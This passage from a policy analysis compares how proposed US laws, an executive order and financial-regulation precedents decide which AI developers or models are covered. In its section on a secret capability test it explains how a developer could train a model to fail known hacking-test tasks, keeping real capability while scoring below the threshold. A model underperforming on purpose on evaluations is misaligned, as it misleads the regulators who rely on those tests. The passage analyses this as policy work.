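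A law could avoid these problems by covering models that have dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. But developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties, because finding one would bring them under the law.

They also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own a highly capable agent that lacks information about pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the two together would be more dangerous than either alone.

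This second argument supports duties that apply to the whole company, but it doesn't show that the law should use the company's features to decide whom to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use one large model as the trigger and then regulate everything its developer does. They prefer a company-based trigger because they expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models, so a legislature would update the threshold less often.

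The sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities comparable to a typical person's. This test avoids counting operations, but a company could argue that its research has a narrower aim, or that most of its new data centre is for serving customers rather than research.

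Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. One is that a company could split its research budget among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. They are more worried by the objection that companies well behind the frontier might build models that help people make biological weapons. They answer that the most advanced developers would still create risks of their own, so a law aimed at them would remain necessary, even if no longer enough. If only a few smaller companies were building such models, a second company-based law might cover them. If there were more, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer.

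DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download, is only months behind the leading closed models. If gaps stay this short, a dangerous ability that first appears at a company spending billions could be available to everyone within a year. A spending test would then give the government early warning of the danger but would not cover all the developers who later build models with the same ability.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

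In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It copied the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and their $500 million revenue test for large developers. But it counted a developer as a frontier developer only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million. Both revenue tests used the preceding calendar year.

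The $50 million floor would have excluded a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which the state laws put in their lower tier. The laboratory might have escaped the state laws too, because the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, this was likely to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most.

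On 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they had developed as part of the same project, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

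The new bill keeps the compute threshold. (The copy that the U.S. House of Representatives hosts on Trahan's website prints it as "10✖26", which must mean 10^26.) The money tests are very different:

| Tier | Test, in addition to a model above 10^26 operations | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new model and on safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
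| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion *and* at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The sponsors therefore dropped the revenue floor for the lowest tier and adopted a version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test for the others. The figures cover the previous 36 months, so $1 billion works out at about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The bill counts money when a company pays or owes it, regardless of the company's accounting. If a developer buys $1.2 billion of chips for training, the whole sum counts at once, even if its accounts spread the cost over five years.

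A developer's tier can change on the first day of any month, which largely removes the delay in California's test. Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion on AI but earned $30 million in the past three years, then starts earning $10 million a month. It becomes a large frontier developer after about three months, rather than in the following January.

However, the bill requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that has spent $20 billion of its investors' money but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier. California's revenue test has the same weakness.

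The definition of an affiliate also has a gap. It covers companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary", but unlike most such definitions, it does not mention direct control. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, so the subsidiary's revenue and spending would not count.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The power applies to developers in every tier, but only to models above 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use it against a model like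 V4-Pro, however dangerous it turned out to be. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws the same contrast between the state bills and the EU AI Act, which lets the EU designate smaller models.

### Blueprints from outside Congress

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint titled *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover a developer that has both trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

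As with SB 1047's cost test, the effect depends on the price of compute. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the spending test adds almost nothing. At 25 cents, a developer could train three such models in a year for $75 million and remain outside the law. The test counts only the previous year's spending. A company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and then cut its training budget to $50 million in 2027 would no longer be covered in 2028, even if millions of people still used the model.

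ARI treats the compute threshold as temporary. The regulator would have to review it at fixed intervals and adjust it as it became a worse proxy. The regulator would replace it "in time" with a workable definition based on capabilities, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. ARI does not say which capabilities would count.

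OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 contains no numbers and leaves its thresholds for others to specify. Under the blueprint, "large frontier developers" would have yearly audits, the "most capable" models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, and developers "above specified capability thresholds" would undergo regular outside assessments. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the blueprint with a commentary.

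Khan points out that OpenAI's promise to protect startups depends entirely on the threshold, which is undefined. She also warns that CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests, particularly for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If those test results decided which developers needed outside assessments, the companies would help set the law's scope as well as its testing methods.

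Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, has a danger test similar to the FRONTIER Act's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

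Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a rival bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

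### What "and" and "or" do

A law that joins two tests with "and" covers only developers that meet both. Adding a test this way can exclude developers that pose little risk, but it can also exclude dangerous ones. It also makes the law easier to avoid, because a company near both thresholds has to stay below only one of them. If the law uses "or" instead, it covers developers that meet either test, so it misses fewer dangerous developers but includes more harmless ones.

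The choice matters most when the two tests cover different companies. The four developers below are invented. Ashgrove is a research laboratory with rich investors and few customers. Tolland is a software company that gets excellent results from fairly small models. Merrin is a telephone company that has trained one large, mediocre model, at 60 cents per 10^18 operations. Sorrel is a startup whose small general-purpose model is unusually good at helping people design viruses.

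| | Ashgrove | Tolland | Merrin | Sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, in operations | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Revenue, last calendar year | $20 million | $8 billion | $30 billion | $5 million |
| Revenue, past 36 months | $30 million | $20 billion | $90 billion | $12 million |
| General-purpose AI research, past year | $1.5 billion | $4 billion | $150 million | $30 million |
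| All AI development, past 36 months | $2.5 billion | $9 billion | $250 million | $60 million |
| Training alone, past year | $400 million | $500 million | $72 million | $10 million |
| **June draft** | Not covered | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| **ARI blueprint** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
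| **$1 billion a year in research** | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **10^26 operations *or* $1 billion a year** | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The June draft does worst because it covers only Merrin, which has a weak model but many telephone customers. The FRONTIER Act at least covers Ashgrove as well, and it puts Merrin in the lowest tier because Merrin spends little on AI.

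Tolland spends $4 billion a year on AI research and has excellent models, but all three proposals that combine compute with other criteria using "and" miss it because they require 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers Tolland, and so does the "or" test in the last row. The "or" test also covers Merrin, which may not matter much if the duties are light. If the duties included a government examination, Merrin would take up the time of experts who could be examining Tolland.

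No combination of compute and money thresholds covers Sorrel, and lowering them far enough to include it would also bring in hundreds of harmless companies. A capability test could cover Sorrel without covering those companies, but someone would have to test its model first, and its compute and budget would give no reason to do so. A law could combine the approaches, for example by covering any developer that meets the compute test *or* whose model shows a listed dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about rewarding ignorance would then apply to Sorrel, unless the government did the testing.

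### Who may change the definition

The June draft left it to Congress to update its definitions. From January 2028, the Director of CAISI would have recommended updates every year, and the Commerce Department could have made rules on details such as when a change to a model is substantial. But these powers and the main transparency duties would have expired three years after enactment. If Congress had passed the draft in late 2026, it would have received only two sets of recommendations before the powers expired.

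The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

This fits poorly with the bill's goal that the thresholds cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to *lower* the compute threshold. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could issue a rule to fix thresholds that cover too many developers, but only Congress could fix thresholds that cover too few. Developers would have some assurance that an official could not suddenly extend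 the law to them, but a company like Tolland might stay outside it for years.

The regulator in ARI's proposal could raise or lower the compute threshold and eventually replace it. This is the broadest power in any of these proposals and the most open to legal challenge.

### Delegation and the courts

Under the US Constitution, Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking one. It did so with parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld the FCC's power to set the charges that telecommunications companies pay to subsidise service.

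In an earlier case, *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court explained that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power. An agency would need no guidance to define "country elevators", a type of grain store exempt from certain pollution rules, but it needs substantial guidance to set air standards that affect the whole economy. A power to redefine "frontier model" falls somewhere in between, because it would affect few companies but could impose heavy duties on them. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to match the thresholds to catastrophic risk would very probably be enough guidance. An instruction to adopt "a workable capabilities-based definition", without specifying which capabilities count or how dangerous they must be, would be easier to challenge in court.

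The agency must also stay within the words of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide what a law means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. But Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned properly. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. If a statute let ARI's regulator only "adjust the compute threshold", a court would probably not let it switch to a capability test, so Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

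Even with clear authority, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its decision. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out this process, although it calls for institutions that can update their standards. The process is slow, but it gives the public a chance to object and lets companies plan ahead. A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain the rule sensibly. An agency that chose a capability threshold would therefore have to explain why it trusted the benchmark and why it drew the line at, for example, 70% rather than 60%.

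Developers could use these protections more easily than the public. A company that a new definition brings under the law could normally sue because it would have to pay to comply. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold and released a company from its duties, a safety group would have to show that the change caused its members a concrete injury, and a slightly higher risk of a future catastrophe might not qualify. Nobody could sue over a CAISI recommendation to Congress, because it would have no legal effect.

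Congress also could not give each of its houses a veto like the one that the European Parliament and the Council each have over the Commission's changes to the AI Act. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. To overturn a new definition of "frontier model", both houses would have to pass a measure and send it to the president, whose officials would usually have written the definition.

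## The US executive order of 2026: designation by a classified test

While Congress debates these bills, the executive branch has adopted its own test. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs security agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, such as finding flaws in software. The measurements and the threshold are secret.

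Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that malicious hackers could use its Mythos model to find and exploit such flaws (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). According to O'Brien, Trump had nevertheless postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks before because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

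### How section 3 works

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also calls for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

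The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Grammatically, "such a determination" seems to mean determining the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also giving the Director the final decision on whether a particular model meets the threshold. The drafters probably intended this, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

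The NSA, an intelligence agency, is an unusual choice. The government's main AI testing unit has been CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which shares information about models' capabilities with the public, according to Gizmodo. The order does not mention CAISI and gives only a consulting role to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Section 3(a) measures only cyber capabilities, so a model's training compute and its developer's revenue are irrelevant. A small model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking, but an ability to help people design biological viruses would not count, however dangerous.

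In May, before Trump signed the order, ARI (2026) advised the White House to select developers rather than individual models. It argued that a frontier system's abilities come from a combination of baseline models, compute and scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. An agency that tests a model with basic scaffolding could therefore underestimate what the same model can do in a better system.

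Section 3(b) describes what a developer can do under a voluntary framework, which the agencies also had 60 days to design. Suppose a company called Hallmere plans to finish a model in March 2027. In February it asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, and the government says yes. Hallmere gives the government access on 1 March, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. On 31 March it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as banks and power companies, so that they can strengthen their defences. Hallmere and the government have chosen these partners together.

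The review can last up to 30 days before the model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as up to 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model to themselves, so Hallmere's public release could come well after 31 March.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these ten days after the signing.

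### Three models held back in June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and the company took both models offline worldwide. The government had never used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed to obtain government records.

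On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it had agreed to this at the government's request, but that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

The bureau lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days. By 8 July, the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

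These appear to be the only models the government is publicly known to have held back. All three cases came before the agencies finished the framework, so they show how the administration acted without one.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, and observers had expected to see the rest. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

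The White House went over the framework with companies the next day. Sources told Axios that it covers a model only if the model is closed-source, is state-of-the-art and poses a national security risk. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would keep models in high-security environments during the review and log who accessed them. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part.

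If this report is accurate, the framework differs from the order in at least two ways. Under the order, a model is covered if it scores high enough on the cyber tests. The framework seems to also require that the model be closed and at the cutting edge, so a model could pass the NSA's threshold and still not be covered by the framework. The framework's "national security risks" may also extend beyond hacking to include biological weapons.

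Accounts of the exemption for open models differ. Axios reported that the framework excludes open models generally and that nothing in it restricts them after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as applying to open-weight models made by US companies. The difference would formally affect Chinese models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It would probably have little practical effect, because the government can review a model before release only if the developer hands it over, and a Chinese company is unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

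The exemption is hard to justify by risk alone. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a review before release is more useful for open models. The best argument for the exemption is that open models tend to trail the leading closed ones. By the time an open model can carry out a serious cyberattack, the NSA should have seen the same ability in a closed model and warned the companies that run critical infrastructure. This argument holds only if those companies have time to fix their systems before open models catch up, and DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models in reasoning by only three to six months.

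### The lawsuit over disclosure

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September and asked the court to order faster processing. A week later, a coalition told Trump in a letter published by ARI that the framework "must be public".

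On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found but had to provide an index of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another record is a 24 May draft of the order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.

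The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September. These dates suggest that the government was treating at least one model as covered more than a month before it finished the framework and was still clearing partners six weeks after. The index does not name the models or the companies.

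One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is FOIA's first exemption, which protects information properly classified for national security. But in August, the official spoke of the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or it may consider only some passages classified. If only some passages are classified, it would normally have to release the rest, but it says it cannot separate out anything releasable.

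Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November, and the framework still appears unpublished in early December. Protect Democracy's suit does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so developers may not learn where the threshold is even if the group wins.

### The case for a secret test

The government has defended its secrecy mainly by saying that disclosure would damage national security. A more specific argument for keeping a capability test secret is that developers can train a model to do badly on tests they know.

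Suppose a public test has 200 hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it completes 60% of them. A developer whose model completes 80% could train it to fail 50 of the tasks it completes, lowering its score to 55%. The model would still be almost as good at attacking any software not in the test. If the tasks are secret, the developer has to make the model worse at hacking in general to get a lower score, which is what the agencies would want.

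Publishing the tasks could also be dangerous. A realistic test might use flaws that software companies have not yet fixed, and the choice of tasks could show foreign governments what the NSA knows.

Supporters can add that a capability test measures the actual danger more directly than compute or revenue does, if the measurements are reliable. The agencies can also revise a secret test as soon as hacking methods change. A regulator that has to publish a draft and consider comments might take a year, and several new generations of models could go on sale in that time.

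These arguments justify hiding the tasks, but they are weaker reasons for hiding everything else. Exam boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and often the pass mark. The NSA could likewise publish what it tests, for example whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help, and how often a model must succeed. It could also publish who decides, how long a decision takes and what evidence a developer may submit.

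The threshold may not stay secret, because section 3(b) lets developers ask whether models "under development" are covered. Hallmere could submit four versions that score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on its own hacking test. If the government says that only the last two are covered, Hallmere learns that the threshold corresponds to a score of roughly 50 to 60 on that test. The government could prevent this by limiting the number of requests, but that would make the scheme less useful to honest developers.

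The argument about gaming also depends on developers having a reason to avoid being covered. If participation is truly voluntary, a developer that does not want a review need not ask for one. It needs to manipulate the test only if refusing is risky, so the argument is strongest if the critics are right that the scheme is not really voluntary.

### The case against it

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. They can ask, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when a developer has already paid for training and probably planned the launch. A developer covered by the EU AI Act or the state laws can estimate its compute before training starts, whereas Hallmere can find out whether its model meets the threshold only when a delay is most expensive. If it expects to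 lead its rivals for three months, a 30-day review uses up a third of that time.

Secrecy is worse for companies that officials have not briefed. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the covered models, the thresholds or the trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the rules favour the large companies that have read them. The three companies that commented on the draft could also try to shape a definition that their smaller competitors have never seen. But sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced models, so some of those competitors may not have to comply with it.

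The order also has no procedure for contesting a designation, and under section 5(c) it creates no right enforceable in court. A developer could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but courts normally require a final decision with legal consequences. The government could reply that designation under a voluntary scheme has no such consequences. If the government then used export controls to hold the model back, that would have legal consequences, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Act. The developer might be left with constitutional claims or an argument that the agency had exceeded its powers.

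The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers, serve as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would lengthen the review, but the government could have its test checked without making it public. It would not help a developer know its status before training.

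The most serious charge, made by the Center for American Progress, is that the scheme's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI agreed to restrict its own launch. It could see what might happen if it refused, even without an order. The think tank adds that a secret process would let a president delay one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested.

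The think tank also overstates its case when it calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). That section disclaims only a licensing requirement created under section 3, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate authority. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Defenders of the scheme can also point out that the government lifted each restriction within three weeks and is not publicly known to have permanently refused any release. But whether the scheme amounts to licensing does not depend on how quickly officials grant approval. It depends on whether a developer could have said no, and after 12 June OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could.

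### Whether a voluntary scheme needs a precise definition

If refusing a review had no consequences, a vague definition would do little harm. A developer that wrongly thought its model fell below the threshold would break no law, and one that was unsure could ask the agencies or ignore the scheme. The agencies could start with a rough idea of which models worried them and refine it with experience. A statute with fines needs a more precise definition, because developers have to know what they must do to avoid being fined.

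A vague definition can reduce participation in a voluntary scheme, even though nobody is punished for misunderstanding it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

The more developers risk by refusing to take part, the more they need a precise threshold. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become standards of care, which courts use to judge whether a company has been negligent. If criminals used Hallmere's model to attack a hospital and Hallmere had not asked for a review, the hospital's lawyers could argue that a careful developer would have asked. Hallmere could not show that its model was clearly below the threshold, because it does not know where the threshold is.

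If the government is also prepared to use export controls against developers that refuse, the definition needs to be at least as precise as one in a statute. Under the order, a developer has only the answer that officials give it, whereas a company covered by a statute would normally have a published text, a procedure and recourse to a court. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, at least states publicly how dangerous a model must be before the government can suspend it.

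A public threshold also helps developers that fall below it, because they can release their models without asking anyone. If the threshold is secret, a cautious developer may submit every model it makes, including harmless ones that the NSA then spends time testing, while a reckless developer may submit none. Which models get reviewed would then depend partly on how cautious their developers are, and the NSA could know least about the developers it has most reason to worry about.

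## Finance: designating systemically important firms

Financial regulators have been designating firms for more than a decade. They have published their reasons, recorded their votes and lost a case in court. In the 2008 crisis, losses at the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers spread through the financial system. No US regulator had supervised these firms as closely as a large bank. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set an asset threshold for stricter bank regulation and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) with the power to designate individual non-banks. At about the same time, the Basel Committee, where national bank regulators agree common standards, began scoring the world's largest banks to decide how much extra capital they need. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for covering AI companies rather than models draws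 on financial regulation of this kind.

### How the Council designates a company

The Treasury secretary chairs the Council, and the heads of the main financial regulators sit on it. Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the Council can place a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the secretary, vote to do so. A full Council has ten voting members, so a designation needs seven votes.

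A company is eligible for designation if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. The Council must then find either that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability, or that the company's size, activities or links to other firms could do so even without distress. Congress listed ten factors to consider, including debt, reliance on short-term funding, importance as a lender and existing regulation. The Council can add any other "risk-related" factor it considers appropriate. The statute does not weight the factors, just as the EU AI Act does not weight the seven criteria in its Annex XIII.

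The Council's 2012 guidance divided the work into three stages. In Stage 1, the Council looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. In Stage 2, it studied those companies using mostly public and regulatory information. It waited until Stage 3 to tell a company that it was under review, invite evidence and offer a hearing. The Stage 1 thresholds were therefore only a first filter, and California's working group later recommended the same role for training compute.

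The early stages drew criticism because companies could not see them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the process lacked transparency and a consistent methodology, according to a senator's summary at a U.S. Senate hearing. In 2015, the Council agreed to notify companies earlier.

Designation is expensive for a company. The Federal Reserve must set requirements for a designated company's capital, cash reserves, risk management and plan for being wound up if it fails. The insurer Prudential estimated that complying cost it an extra $135 million a year.

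### Four companies, from designation to release

The Council has designated four non-banks, all between July 2013 and December 2014 (Dechert, *And Then There Was One*, 2017). None is still designated.

| Company | Designated | Released | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016, by the Council | Shrank by more than half |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017, by the Council | Shrank by about 10% |
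| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018, by the Council | Assets grew by 17% |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court | Later split off a business with about $220 billion in assets |

Designation worked as Congress presumably hoped for GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. After it was designated, the company sold businesses and cut its heavy reliance on short-term funding. According to FSOC, GE Capital asked for its designation to be lifted on 31 March 2016, and the Council lifted it on 28 June after meeting with the company and its regulators.

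AIG is weaker evidence that designation makes companies safer. Its assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016, but most of the restructuring came before the designation (Congressional Research Service, *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*). The Council released AIG by six votes to three, with one member recused (Turner, 2017, *FSOC rescinds AIG's SIFI designation*). A release also requires two-thirds of the voting members then serving. Six is two-thirds of nine but not of ten, so the Council must have left the recused member out of the count.

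In 2015, FSOC's staff recommended keeping Prudential's designation, according to a resolution FSOC published. By 2018, Prudential had more assets, and its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) had grown by 37%. But President Trump's appointees now controlled FSOC, and they removed the designation. The law scholar Kress argues in *The Last SIFI* that this was illegal. FSOC's own procedures called for it to focus on what had changed since its last review, but it instead decided that its predecessors had overestimated how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis. Part of its evidence was how AIG's customers had behaved in 2008, when an $85 billion government bailout was reassuring them.

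Kress is persuasive about the evidence but goes too far in saying that the Council ignored how other regulators supervised Prudential. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Council cited changes in state insurance regulation, as well as lower debt and smaller links to the largest banks. The question was unlikely to reach a court because Section 113 lets a company challenge its designation but gives no similar right to people who think the Council should have kept a designation in place.

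One Council member worried instead that FSOC was releasing Prudential without applying half of the statutory test. The Council had designated the company only because of the possible effects of its distress, and had never considered whether its size and activities were themselves a threat. FSOC published this concern with its decision.

### What the court found missing in MetLife's case

The Council designated MetLife 17 months after telling the company it was under review. Staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. The Council then voted nine to one for designation and gave its reasons in a decision of about 300 pages.

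MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She could do so only if the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which courts usually uphold an agency's decision if the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its reasoning. She found three faults in the Council's decision.

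Under its 2012 guidance, the Council would use a company's debt, short-term funding and existing regulation "to assess the vulnerability" of the company to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it used these factors only to judge how much damage distress would do, and did not assess how likely distress was. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons. The Council could do neither, because it insisted in court that its policy had not changed.

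The Council also had not estimated how much damage MetLife could do to the economy. Its guidance defined a threat as something severe enough to "inflict significant damage on the broader economy". To show such a threat, the Council added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife. For example, investors held $30.6 billion in one kind of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses". MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if the company did not pay. The Council refused because creditors might sell the collateral quickly and push down prices for everyone. This concern was reasonable, but the Council estimated neither the creditors' losses nor the fall in prices. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

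Finally, the Council had deliberately ignored the cost to MetLife, arguing that Dodd-Frank did not require it to consider costs. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not find it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants without considering cost. Dodd-Frank also uses the word "appropriate", but only for "risk-related" factors. Collyer treated cost as risk-related, accepting that billions of dollars in new costs could themselves make MetLife more likely to fail.

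The cost ruling is the most debatable of the three. The Federal Reserve had not yet written its rules for designated insurers, so nobody could say precisely what they would cost. But the Council had assumed the rules would bring benefits, so it is hard to justify its refusal to consider their costs.

The government appealed, and FSOC (2016) argued in its brief that its guidance had never committed it to assessing the likelihood of distress or specific losses. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) argued in another brief that the ruling would undermine Congress's plan for firms that threaten the financial system. The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the questions, and Collyer's ruling does not bind other judges.

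The Council had said it would estimate how likely a company was to fail, and Collyer held it to that commitment. She did not rule that Dodd-Frank always requires such an estimate. If the Council had openly withdrawn the commitment and explained why, it might have won on this point, though it would still have had to consider cost.

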